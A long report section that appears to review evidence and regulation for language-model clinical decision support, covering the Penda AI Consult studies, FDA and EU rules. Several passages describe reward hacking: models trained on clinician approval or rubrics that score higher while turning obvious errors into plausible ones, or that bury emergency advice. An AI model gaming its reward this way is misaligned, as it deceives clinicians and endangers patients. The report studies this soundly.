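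| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them judged the same visit, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, lower than the rough estimate of just under 0.4 for HealthBench. Random disagreement would usually hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, so it doesn't explain the difference found here.

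A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, so an officer who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer would appear to have made an error. The tool prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study, notes written with it had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. This may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. It is a less convincing explanation for the improvement in treatment, where the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

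All 36 officers who answered a survey about AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, although 21 others who had access didn't respond. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

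### A randomised trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed patients much more closely. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

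The trial's main measure for comparing groups was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failures. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

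| Endpoint | Who decides it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Physician panel | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Physician panel | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High satisfaction | Patient | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failure | Patient's report, then physician panel | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | Recorded event | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

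A ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first three rows, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last two. The improvements in the notes are clear, but the results for satisfaction, treatment failure, and death or admission are compatible with no effect.

Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) compared with 94 of 4,654 (2.0%). The adjusted ratio favors the tool instead, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

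The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Death and hospital admission were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients.

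The notes may also have improved more than the care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel was sometimes rating GPT-4o's text. The researchers found no significant improvement in the specific decisions they examined, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure or referring malnourished children, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, so the tool probably changed some prescriptions.

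Differences in how Penda promoted the tool could matter too. In the 2025 study, managers coached officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The trial added no such incentives.

### Endpoints and clinicians' judgement

A trial can count deaths and hospital admissions without a reviewer, although clinicians decide whom to admit. It can count a diagnostic error only if a reviewer recognises it. This difference is especially important for systems trained on clinicians' judgements. If physicians reward thorough-looking notes during training and a second group of physicians judges the trial, both groups may favour the same superficial qualities, and the system would then do well in the trial whether or not patients benefited.

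Endpoints that matter more to patients are harder to link to the tool. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this trade-off, noting that many other factors affect mortality. Some researchers therefore choose errors as the main endpoint, even where deaths are common. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned randomised trial of language-model advice, with 1,000 intensive care patients in Massachusetts. Its main endpoint is a combined count of medical errors, and staff will know which group each patient is in.

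A trial can use death as its endpoint if it focuses on patients at high risk. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of software (not a language model) that reads heart tracings and alerts doctors to high-risk ones. Among patients with high-risk tracings, 0.2% died of heart disease when doctors received alerts and 2.4% when they did not. The hazard ratio was 0.07 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56), so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Attributing a death to heart disease also takes some judgement, unlike counting all deaths.

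A diagnosis that a specialist later confirms is a useful intermediate endpoint. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heartbeat made a whooshing sound. The clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her avoid missing a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. But specialists examine only the patients whom officers refer. A trial that counted confirmed diagnoses would also need to follow up some patients who were not referred, or it would not find the defects that both the officer and the tool had missed.

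Endpoints based on what patients do can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medication, compared with 12.3% when all their medication was judged appropriate. Patients may have been satisfied because they received the drugs they expected. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. If it is real, a system rewarded when patients don't go elsewhere could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs.

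### Authorised devices with evidence on patient outcomes

Few medical AI products have been tested in trials with patient outcomes as the main endpoint. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred, such as survival, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

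The number of trials is approximate. The paper describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective. The researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any trial not linked there, such as one that began after authorisation. The count is also weak evidence about language models, because 78% of the devices are for radiology. A device can be evaluated without being shown to help patients, so the number shown to help could be lower than three.

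### Ratings, overrides and edits

Everyday use produces far more clinical feedback than a panel of reviewers could. Clinicians click thumbs up or thumbs down, follow or override suggestions, and edit drafts before signing them. A developer could count a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, then train a reward model to predict the click. The developer could also treat a followed suggestion as a success and an overridden one as a failure.

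When a clinician edits a model's draft, the two versions form a preference pair, with the signed version preferred to the draft. *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*, a trial record, describes a workflow that could supply such pairs. A model drafts the summary of a hospital stay, and the physician corrects, expands or shortens it before it enters the patient's record. These edits come from a doctor who knows the patient, unlike the simulated corrections used for radiology reports.

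Doctors can edit a model's draft using knowledge the model doesn't have, which creates a problem for training. If the doctor adds that the patient lives alone, and the model's input didn't include this, training on the edited draft teaches the model to state facts it has no evidence for. Developers would have to remove such additions before training. An unedited draft is also ambiguous, since the doctor may have approved every word or signed without reading it.

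### Clinicians who don't respond

Clinical officers at Penda rated only 19,493 (12.5%) of the 155,450 responses they received from AI Consult. Of these ratings, 94.5% were thumbs up. The approval rate across all responses could be anywhere from 12%, if officers disliked every response they left unrated, to 99%, if they liked every one.

Even a modest difference in response rates distorts the measured approval rate. Suppose clinicians like 800 of 1,000 answers, and rate 10% of those they like and 5% of those they dislike. The developer receives 80 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, so approval appears to be 89% instead of 80%.

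Weighting can correct some of this. If $o_i$ is 1 when a clinician rates answer $i$ and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is the rating, and $e_i$ is the probability of receiving one, average approval over $N$ answers is approximately

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,r_i}{e_i}$$

If night staff rate 5% of answers and day staff rate 20%, each night rating counts four times as much as a day rating. This correction works when recorded facts such as the shift explain who responds, but not when clinicians' opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it, as in the example of the 1,000 answers.

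Response rates also change over time. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025), 28 physicians at a European university hospital first tested an assistant for a month. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, but the amount of feedback fell. Asking clinicians to rate a small random sample of answers would give better information than an optional feedback button, provided nearly all of them replied.

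### What an override means

An override may mean that the advice was wrong, that the clinician was tired of alerts, or that the clinician never saw it. Unusually, AI Consult also ran for officers without access and recorded the alerts it would have shown them, which helps distinguish some of these causes. In the first weeks, officers who could see the alerts left red ones unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as officers who could not, so it would have been a mistake to treat those unresolved alerts as rejections.

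Penda found several reasons why alerts went unresolved. The software was often slow, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. Some alerts asked for tests the clinics didn't have or details officers didn't usually record. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Ignoring that alert corrected the tool's mistake. After Penda made the software faster, adjusted the thresholds and coached officers, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% where the alerts were hidden.

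The trial's panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of their decisions unjustified. Officers had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those cases, even if all 232 refusals were unjustified. A record of only "accepted" or "overridden" would not show most of the problems the panel found.

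### What acceptance means

Clinicians also accept harmful advice, as the experiments with planted errors showed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) found the same in ordinary care. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to consult an earlier version of AI Consult. The reviewers considered 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Officers appeared to adopt 67 of these, fully or in part. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

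The tool led officers to change something in 552 visits and nothing in the other 917. If the 67 harmful cases are among those 552, officers acted on 58% of the responses with harmful advice and 36% of the rest. A reward for acceptance would then have given the harmful responses a higher average score than the others.

This doesn't show that officers preferred bad advice. The most common harmful recommendation was an inappropriate drug, and the tool may sometimes have endorsed a prescription the officer already wanted. Sound advice often calls for another test or a longer examination, which takes more effort. In either case, acceptance partly measures convenience and agreement with the officers' habits, and a policy trained on acceptance would learn to provide both.

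### Judgements that the tool has changed

Clinicians who use a system learn from it. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record received a red signal at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, and stayed at 45% to 50% among officers without it. This is probably good for patients, but it makes the feedback harder to interpret. As officers stop making simple mistakes, a larger share of the remaining alerts will concern difficult cases or be wrong. Officers may then accept a smaller share of alerts even though the tool is no worse.

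Penda's clinical officers gave a thumbs down in about 13% of their ratings in the first two weeks, and in 4% to 7% in later weeks. The advice may have improved, since Penda was refining the model's instructions during the early period. Officers may also have adopted the tool's standards, or those who disliked it may have stopped rating it.

Incentives also distort the feedback. Penda told each clinical officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. An officer can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by rewording the note until GPT-4o no longer flags it. Because GPT-4o both raises the alert and decides whether the problem remains, rewarding the system for cleared alerts would mean rewarding it according to its own judgment.

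There is some evidence that notes shifted toward what a model rates highly. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work toward it. GPT-4.1 might instead have detected real improvements that physicians missed, and the ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

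### Disclosure of training on feedback

Clinicians' feedback can shape a system without being used as a reward. Penda changed AI Consult's instructions and alert thresholds in response to clinical officers' comments in surveys and meetings, but the general model behind it, GPT-4o, received no extra training for the task. Hospital doctors edit the notes that CLR-voyance drafts, but the training described by Nagar and colleagues didn't use those edits as a reward.

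In *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter issue for clinicians, Seugling (2026) reported on 7 December that OpenAI can now train on ChatGPT conversations that use a patient's connected health records, unless the patient switches this off. This permission doesn't establish how OpenAI uses the conversations, which could serve as text to imitate, as new prompts or, where a user rated the answer, as a source of reward.

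A developer could state in a few sentences which feedback it keeps and whether that feedback changes the model itself or only its instructions. It should also state whether it uses the same feedback as evidence that the product works.

### Linking advice, response and outcome

To learn whether advice helped, a developer needs a record of what the clinician planned before seeing it, what the system advised, what the clinician then did and why, and what happened to the patient. The original plan shows whether the advice changed what the clinician did. A short reason for each override, such as "test not available", shows whether the clinician disagreed on medical grounds or was limited by local conditions. Someone outside the clinic should collect the outcome at a fixed time, as the trial's research assistants did.

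The system could also hide some alerts at random. For alerts of type $k$, the effect of showing them is

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{shown},k]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{hidden},k]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if treatment fails and 0 if not. If 6% of treatments fail when the alert is hidden and 4% when it is shown, the effect is −0.02, and that type of advice would earn a reward of 0.02. The clinician's opinion of the alert doesn't enter the calculation.

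Hiding alerts has an ethical limit. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts, hidden from the officer, that recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs. Researchers should therefore randomise only advice whose value is in doubt, such as yellow alerts, or compare two reasonable versions of the same advice.

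Trial designers have to decide whether to randomise alerts or clinicians. If the same clinician sees some alerts and not others, what they learn from the visible alerts will affect how they handle cases where alerts are hidden, and the measured benefit will shrink. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers for this reason. That design captures the effect of learning, but it makes individual alerts harder to compare, because officers who have learned from the alerts no longer trigger the easy ones.

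Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, would take about 32,000 patients with complete follow-up. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial that large is possible. Separate estimates for ten types of alert could take ten times as many patients, so outcomes can help judge broad kinds of advice but not individual answers.

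For most hospitals, patient outcomes will be more practical as a check on training than as the reward itself. Epocrates reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that hospitals keep lists of approved AI tools and track their performance after deployment. A hospital that did this could compare each new version of a model with the previous one on admissions, deaths and later confirmed diagnoses. If clinician approval rose while these outcomes got worse, the hospital could return to the earlier version.

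## Regulation of software trained and tested on clinicians' judgements

US law regulates decision-support software according to its purpose, regardless of how its developer trained it. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. A product built on a language model may be a device, although the model itself isn't.

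The documents in this field differ in legal force. Statutes bind developers. FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets a statute and when it plans to enforce it, but creates no legal duties of its own. A discussion paper is only a request for opinions.

Most AI devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised devices, with no generative AI among them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions one possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may be why the two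 sources differ. Clearance is rarely based on evidence that patients did better, as the count of trials in the previous section showed.

### Decision support that the law exempts

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists the four conditions in the statute. Software must meet all of them:

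- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody intends the professional to rely mainly on the software.

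Whether software is regulated as a medical device often depends on its type of input. A program that measures a heart tracing is a device, while one that reads a doctor's written description of the same tracing may be exempt. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The X-ray models trained with FIRE-MPO would therefore be devices if a company sold them for diagnosis. A model that reads only a patient's notes, as the one in *CLR-voyance* largely does, could qualify for the exemption.

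The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so advice to patients can't qualify. The man with chest pain writes to the system himself, so its developer would need some other reason to stay outside FDA review. The FDA has separate policies for patient software, and it has chosen not to enforce the device rules for some functions.

None of the four conditions concerns training, so a product would have the same legal status whether its developer rewarded the model for patients' survival, for agreement with a guideline or for pleasing clinicians.

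### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a professional only one answer. According to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered "a single, specific, selected output" instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

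This leniency is not a new exemption. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without any action by Congress.

In the guidance's examples, the FDA would not enforce the rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Nor would it enforce them against software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains subject to review, although a similar tool for longer-term risk would not be. The National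 Law Review notes that the agency has deleted most of its earlier language excluding time-critical software, though at least one such passage remains. Closer review of urgent advice is reasonable, since clinicians have the least time to check it.

Covington and the National Law Review both point out that the guidance does not explain how to decide whether only one option is appropriate. A developer would presumably ask clinicians, who often disagree. Suppose three of five physicians choose one drug, two choose another, and both drugs are reasonable. A model trained on the majority vote would learn to recommend only the first drug, which would fall outside the leniency. The developer could find such cases and have the software show both drugs, but only if it had kept the individual votes.

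### Whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice

The last condition in the statute rests on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. The condition is about the software's intended purpose, so it does not require proof that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

The experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt the assumption. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues is the most relevant. Citations are an obvious way to show the basis of advice, but physicians in that experiment often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

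Training by reward can also lead a model to recommend a drug because raters tended to prefer answers that did so, in which case the guideline it cites may have had nothing to do with the recommendation. In the infertility study, for example, the reward did not cover the written reasoning. A clinician can still usefully check whether the guideline supports the drug, but that check does not show how the model arrived at the advice.

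The exemption makes sense for software that works like a searchable textbook. It is harder to defend for a fluent system that reads the whole record and proposes a plan, because checking the plan properly may take as long as making one. Developers could at least let users know who rated the training answers, what instructions the raters had, and how often they disagreed about similar cases.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

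On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its page for the paper, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy may be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the FDA issued an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

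The paper outlines a way to rate risk on two axes: what the software does, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis ranges from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

The fullest account of the paper, by Innolitics, lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the scale. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

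In the chest-pain example, answers A and D both direct the man to do something, and a mistake in either could be severe. Answer C ends by advising him to see a doctor if the pain doesn't settle, and its developer might argue that it only gives information. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The agency would also count the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily, as well as the harm of failing to send those who need it, so a system that sent everyone would do badly too.

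*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) relates the two axes to the usual way of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, reasons that harm becomes more likely as software acts more independently, because people oversee it less. This is true only if its overseers would have noticed its mistakes. A supervised tool whose errors look plausible could do more harm than an autonomous one that rarely errs.

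Covington's lawyers note that the paper does not settle which software counts as a device, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how those levels relate to the three existing legal classes of device.

### Competency tests modelled on clinical training

The FDA is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to a paper quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Developers can't test software on every message a user might type, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency drew on two studies whose researchers consider generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current framework.

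The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam is informative about a doctor partly because someone who can answer its questions usually has related skills that it doesn't test. But a language model can have one of these skills without the others. The model trained in *ConRub-Med*, for example, overtook GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench Hard but stayed far behind it on hard exam questions.

Under the proposal, testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the software on large numbers of test cases without involving patients. The developer would test the finished product, because testing only the underlying model would miss the effects of instructions, filters and alert thresholds. Innolitics lists ten areas to test. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information,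 calculation and communication. The others are consistency, performance across groups of patients, and behaviour when the software can take actions.

Several of these tests would expose faults described earlier. The emergency test checks how long the software takes to tell the user to seek help and whether it avoids giving too much reassurance. The trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which buried emergency advice in long answers, might well fail it.

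Developers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Their rubrics would be based on guidelines or validated by experts, and the judges of the answers, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the company that made the model. The FDA also warns that public test sets can be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or part of a model's training data. Several of the projects described above trained on HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so HealthBench has this last problem.

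Clinical confirmation would follow good benchmark results, and the paper describes five approaches to it. The table lists them in the FDA's order, from least to most rigorous, and adds what each could contribute if the device had learned from clinicians' approval.

| Approach | Procedure | Value for a device trained on clinicians' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on data from past patients | High if the later record contains a confirmed diagnosis |
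| Shadow deployment | Record its advice during real care but hide it from staff | Tests real inputs, but not how staff respond or whether patients benefit |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors consult the device | The script can fix the right diagnosis in advance |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases | Low if the judges share the raters' mistakes |
| Prospective study | Follow patients while the device is in use | High if the main endpoint is the patients' health |

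The FDA's ranking of methods by rigour seems wrong on one point for devices trained on clinicians' judgements. It places clinician adjudication fourth of five, but adjudication repeats the kind of judgement that produced the reward. A retrospective test against biopsies or later diagnoses would be a better check on the raters because it uses information they didn't have. The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device.

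The agency also asks what to compare a device with when no single answer is correct. One option is a panel of clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care", and another is the median clinician. A panel is useful only where a consensus exists, and physicians often disagree. Comparison with the median clinician doesn't require a consensus, but a device could match the median on average and still miss rare emergencies that most doctors would catch. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should derive pass marks, and thinks the FDA should have dealt with this before discussing tests.

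### The same judgements as reward and test

In the proposed process, clinicians could validate the rubrics, mark the outputs and sit on the panel that sets the standard for comparison. If a device were also trained with similar judgements as its reward, it could improve on all these measures while its remaining errors became harder to find.

Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians approve 95% of correct answers, 60% of wrong but plausible answers, and 5% of obviously wrong answers. Training on their approval removes most of the obvious errors but turns many of them into plausible ones. A second panel with the same habits would approve 60% of those plausible errors.

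| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong but plausible | 10% | 23% |
| Obviously wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Answers the panel approves | 73.5% | 85.2% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 9.5% | 16.3% |

The device's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but approval of its answers rose by more than twice as much, and a clinician who relies on approved answers now encounters wrong ones more often. The FDA's independence rule keeps people with a financial interest from grading the test, but it would not prevent this problem because independent physicians, or a language model that grades as they do, can still overlook the same errors.

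A device ought to meet the profession's standard, but training it on that standard is more suspect than a student preparing for a licensing exam, because the standard is incomplete. A student who has learned to recognise heart attacks will also do well on an exam about them, whereas training can run through hundreds of thousands of answers and reinforce whatever earns points on a rubric, even without the skill the rubric is meant to test. The experiments with rubric rewards showed how far a model's score can diverge from its competence.

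Developers can still train on clinicians' judgements. They could use different clinicians for the test and include cases whose correct answer is known from a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a deliberately planted error. They could also tell the regulator which judgements shaped the reward, so that reviewers can give less weight to results on the same criteria.

Many companies could not provide that information because they build on another company's model. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its plans for notifying customers of updates. Innolitics' account of the proposal does not specifically list rewards or raters, but they would be simple to add. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes,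 and the company selling the device would still have to prove it safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring

The FDA also asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The agency asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

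Innolitics strongly supports trading studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring covers real patients and continues when the product changes. The firm has campaigned for this since 2024 and sells related services, but it is right about the limits of a single early study.

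Monitoring can miss faults that the original test also missed. Repeating a benchmark shows whether a device has got worse since approval, but if the device already gave plausible wrong advice that the benchmark failed to detect, its score would stay level.

Clinicians can find such errors by reviewing samples, but they have to read many answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they have to read about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming they recognise every dangerous answer. If they miss two-thirds, as physicians did with the planted errors in draft messages, they have to read about 9,000. Patients receive the device's advice while this review is under way, so relying on it is easier to defend for poison ivy than for chest pain.

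It is uncertain whether the FDA would follow through. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed some questions left open at approval to be answered with later data, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### Change control plans

A maker normally needs to consider a new FDA submission when it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan avoids this because the agency approves certain changes in advance. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress authorised them by law in 2022. The FDA's non-binding guidance asks makers to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

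Such a plan could cover a system that learns from feedback if the learning happens in steps. For example, a maker might plan to retrain the model every three months on doctors' corrections that a second doctor has checked. The device's purpose would stay the same, and the plan would specify which corrections qualify, which parts of the model may change, what tests the new version must pass, and when the maker must return to the previous version.

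A system that adjusts itself after every thumbs up is much harder to cover in a plan, because nobody can describe its changes in advance. By the time a test has finished, the tested version is no longer in use. The Norwegian Directorate of Health reports that as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously. There is also a medical reason for caution, since clinical officers in Nairobi rated few of the responses and sometimes adopted harmful ones.

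Even a plan with fixed tests can let an unacceptable version through if the maker uses the tests too often. Suppose each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A plan should therefore require new test cases for each release and a record of every version that failed.

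Some changes come from outside the company, as when a device depends on a model that another firm runs and may update without notice. The discussion paper asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates. Contracts can fix the version or require warning of updates, and Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced ones. Lenz points out a related gap in the FDA's quality rules. Under those rules, a design change triggers new testing, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

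### Responses to the consultation

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. They came from patients, care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems. It supports the two axes. But it wants objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a device on them, because two companies might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

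The Chamber would replace general "competency" with evidence on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is a useful correction, because a device could have a high overall score and still fail to recognise emergencies. The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default, arguing that how an output leads to action matters more than who the user is. This is less convincing, because how an output leads to action depends partly on whether the user notices a mistake, and patients are usually less able to do so than doctors.

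ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, asked the FDA to compare devices with the care patients would otherwise get. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the group argues the alternative in many rural and poor areas is a wait of months or no care at all. The same tool can help or harm depending on the alternative. Suppose a tool sends 80 of 100 people with heart attacks to hospital. It helps if only 50 would have gone without it, but does harm if they would otherwise have called a nurse who sends 90. Evidence from people without access to care therefore can't justify selling the same tool to people who have it.

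Physician and hospital organisations also want regulation to reflect risk. The American Medical Association called for oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on the closing date (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In comments on an earlier FDA request, it had argued that existing rules do not fully account for bias, invented content and drift.

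Manufacturers have been more satisfied with the present system. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, their trade group, told the FDA that its existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Some companies, however, want the agency to take the lead. UpDoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that without the FDA's leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors.

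### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. EU law has no exemption like the American one for advice that a professional can review. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI devices that need outside assessment as high-risk and adds further requirements.

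The AI Act comes closer than US law to regulating clinicians' feedback directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label data, to look for bias, and to make training and test data as free of errors as possible. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, so preference pairs should count. It is less clear whether a rubric counts, because a grader uses it to score answers and the model may never see it. Article 10 also doesn't settle what an error is when experts disagree, so a developer could record a majority vote, discard the minority's reasons and plausibly claim to have followed good practice.

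Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Because the Act names this bias, it is more explicit than the US condition on independent review. Awareness may not be enough, though, since in the Pakistan trial faulty advice misled even physicians who had been trained to use AI.

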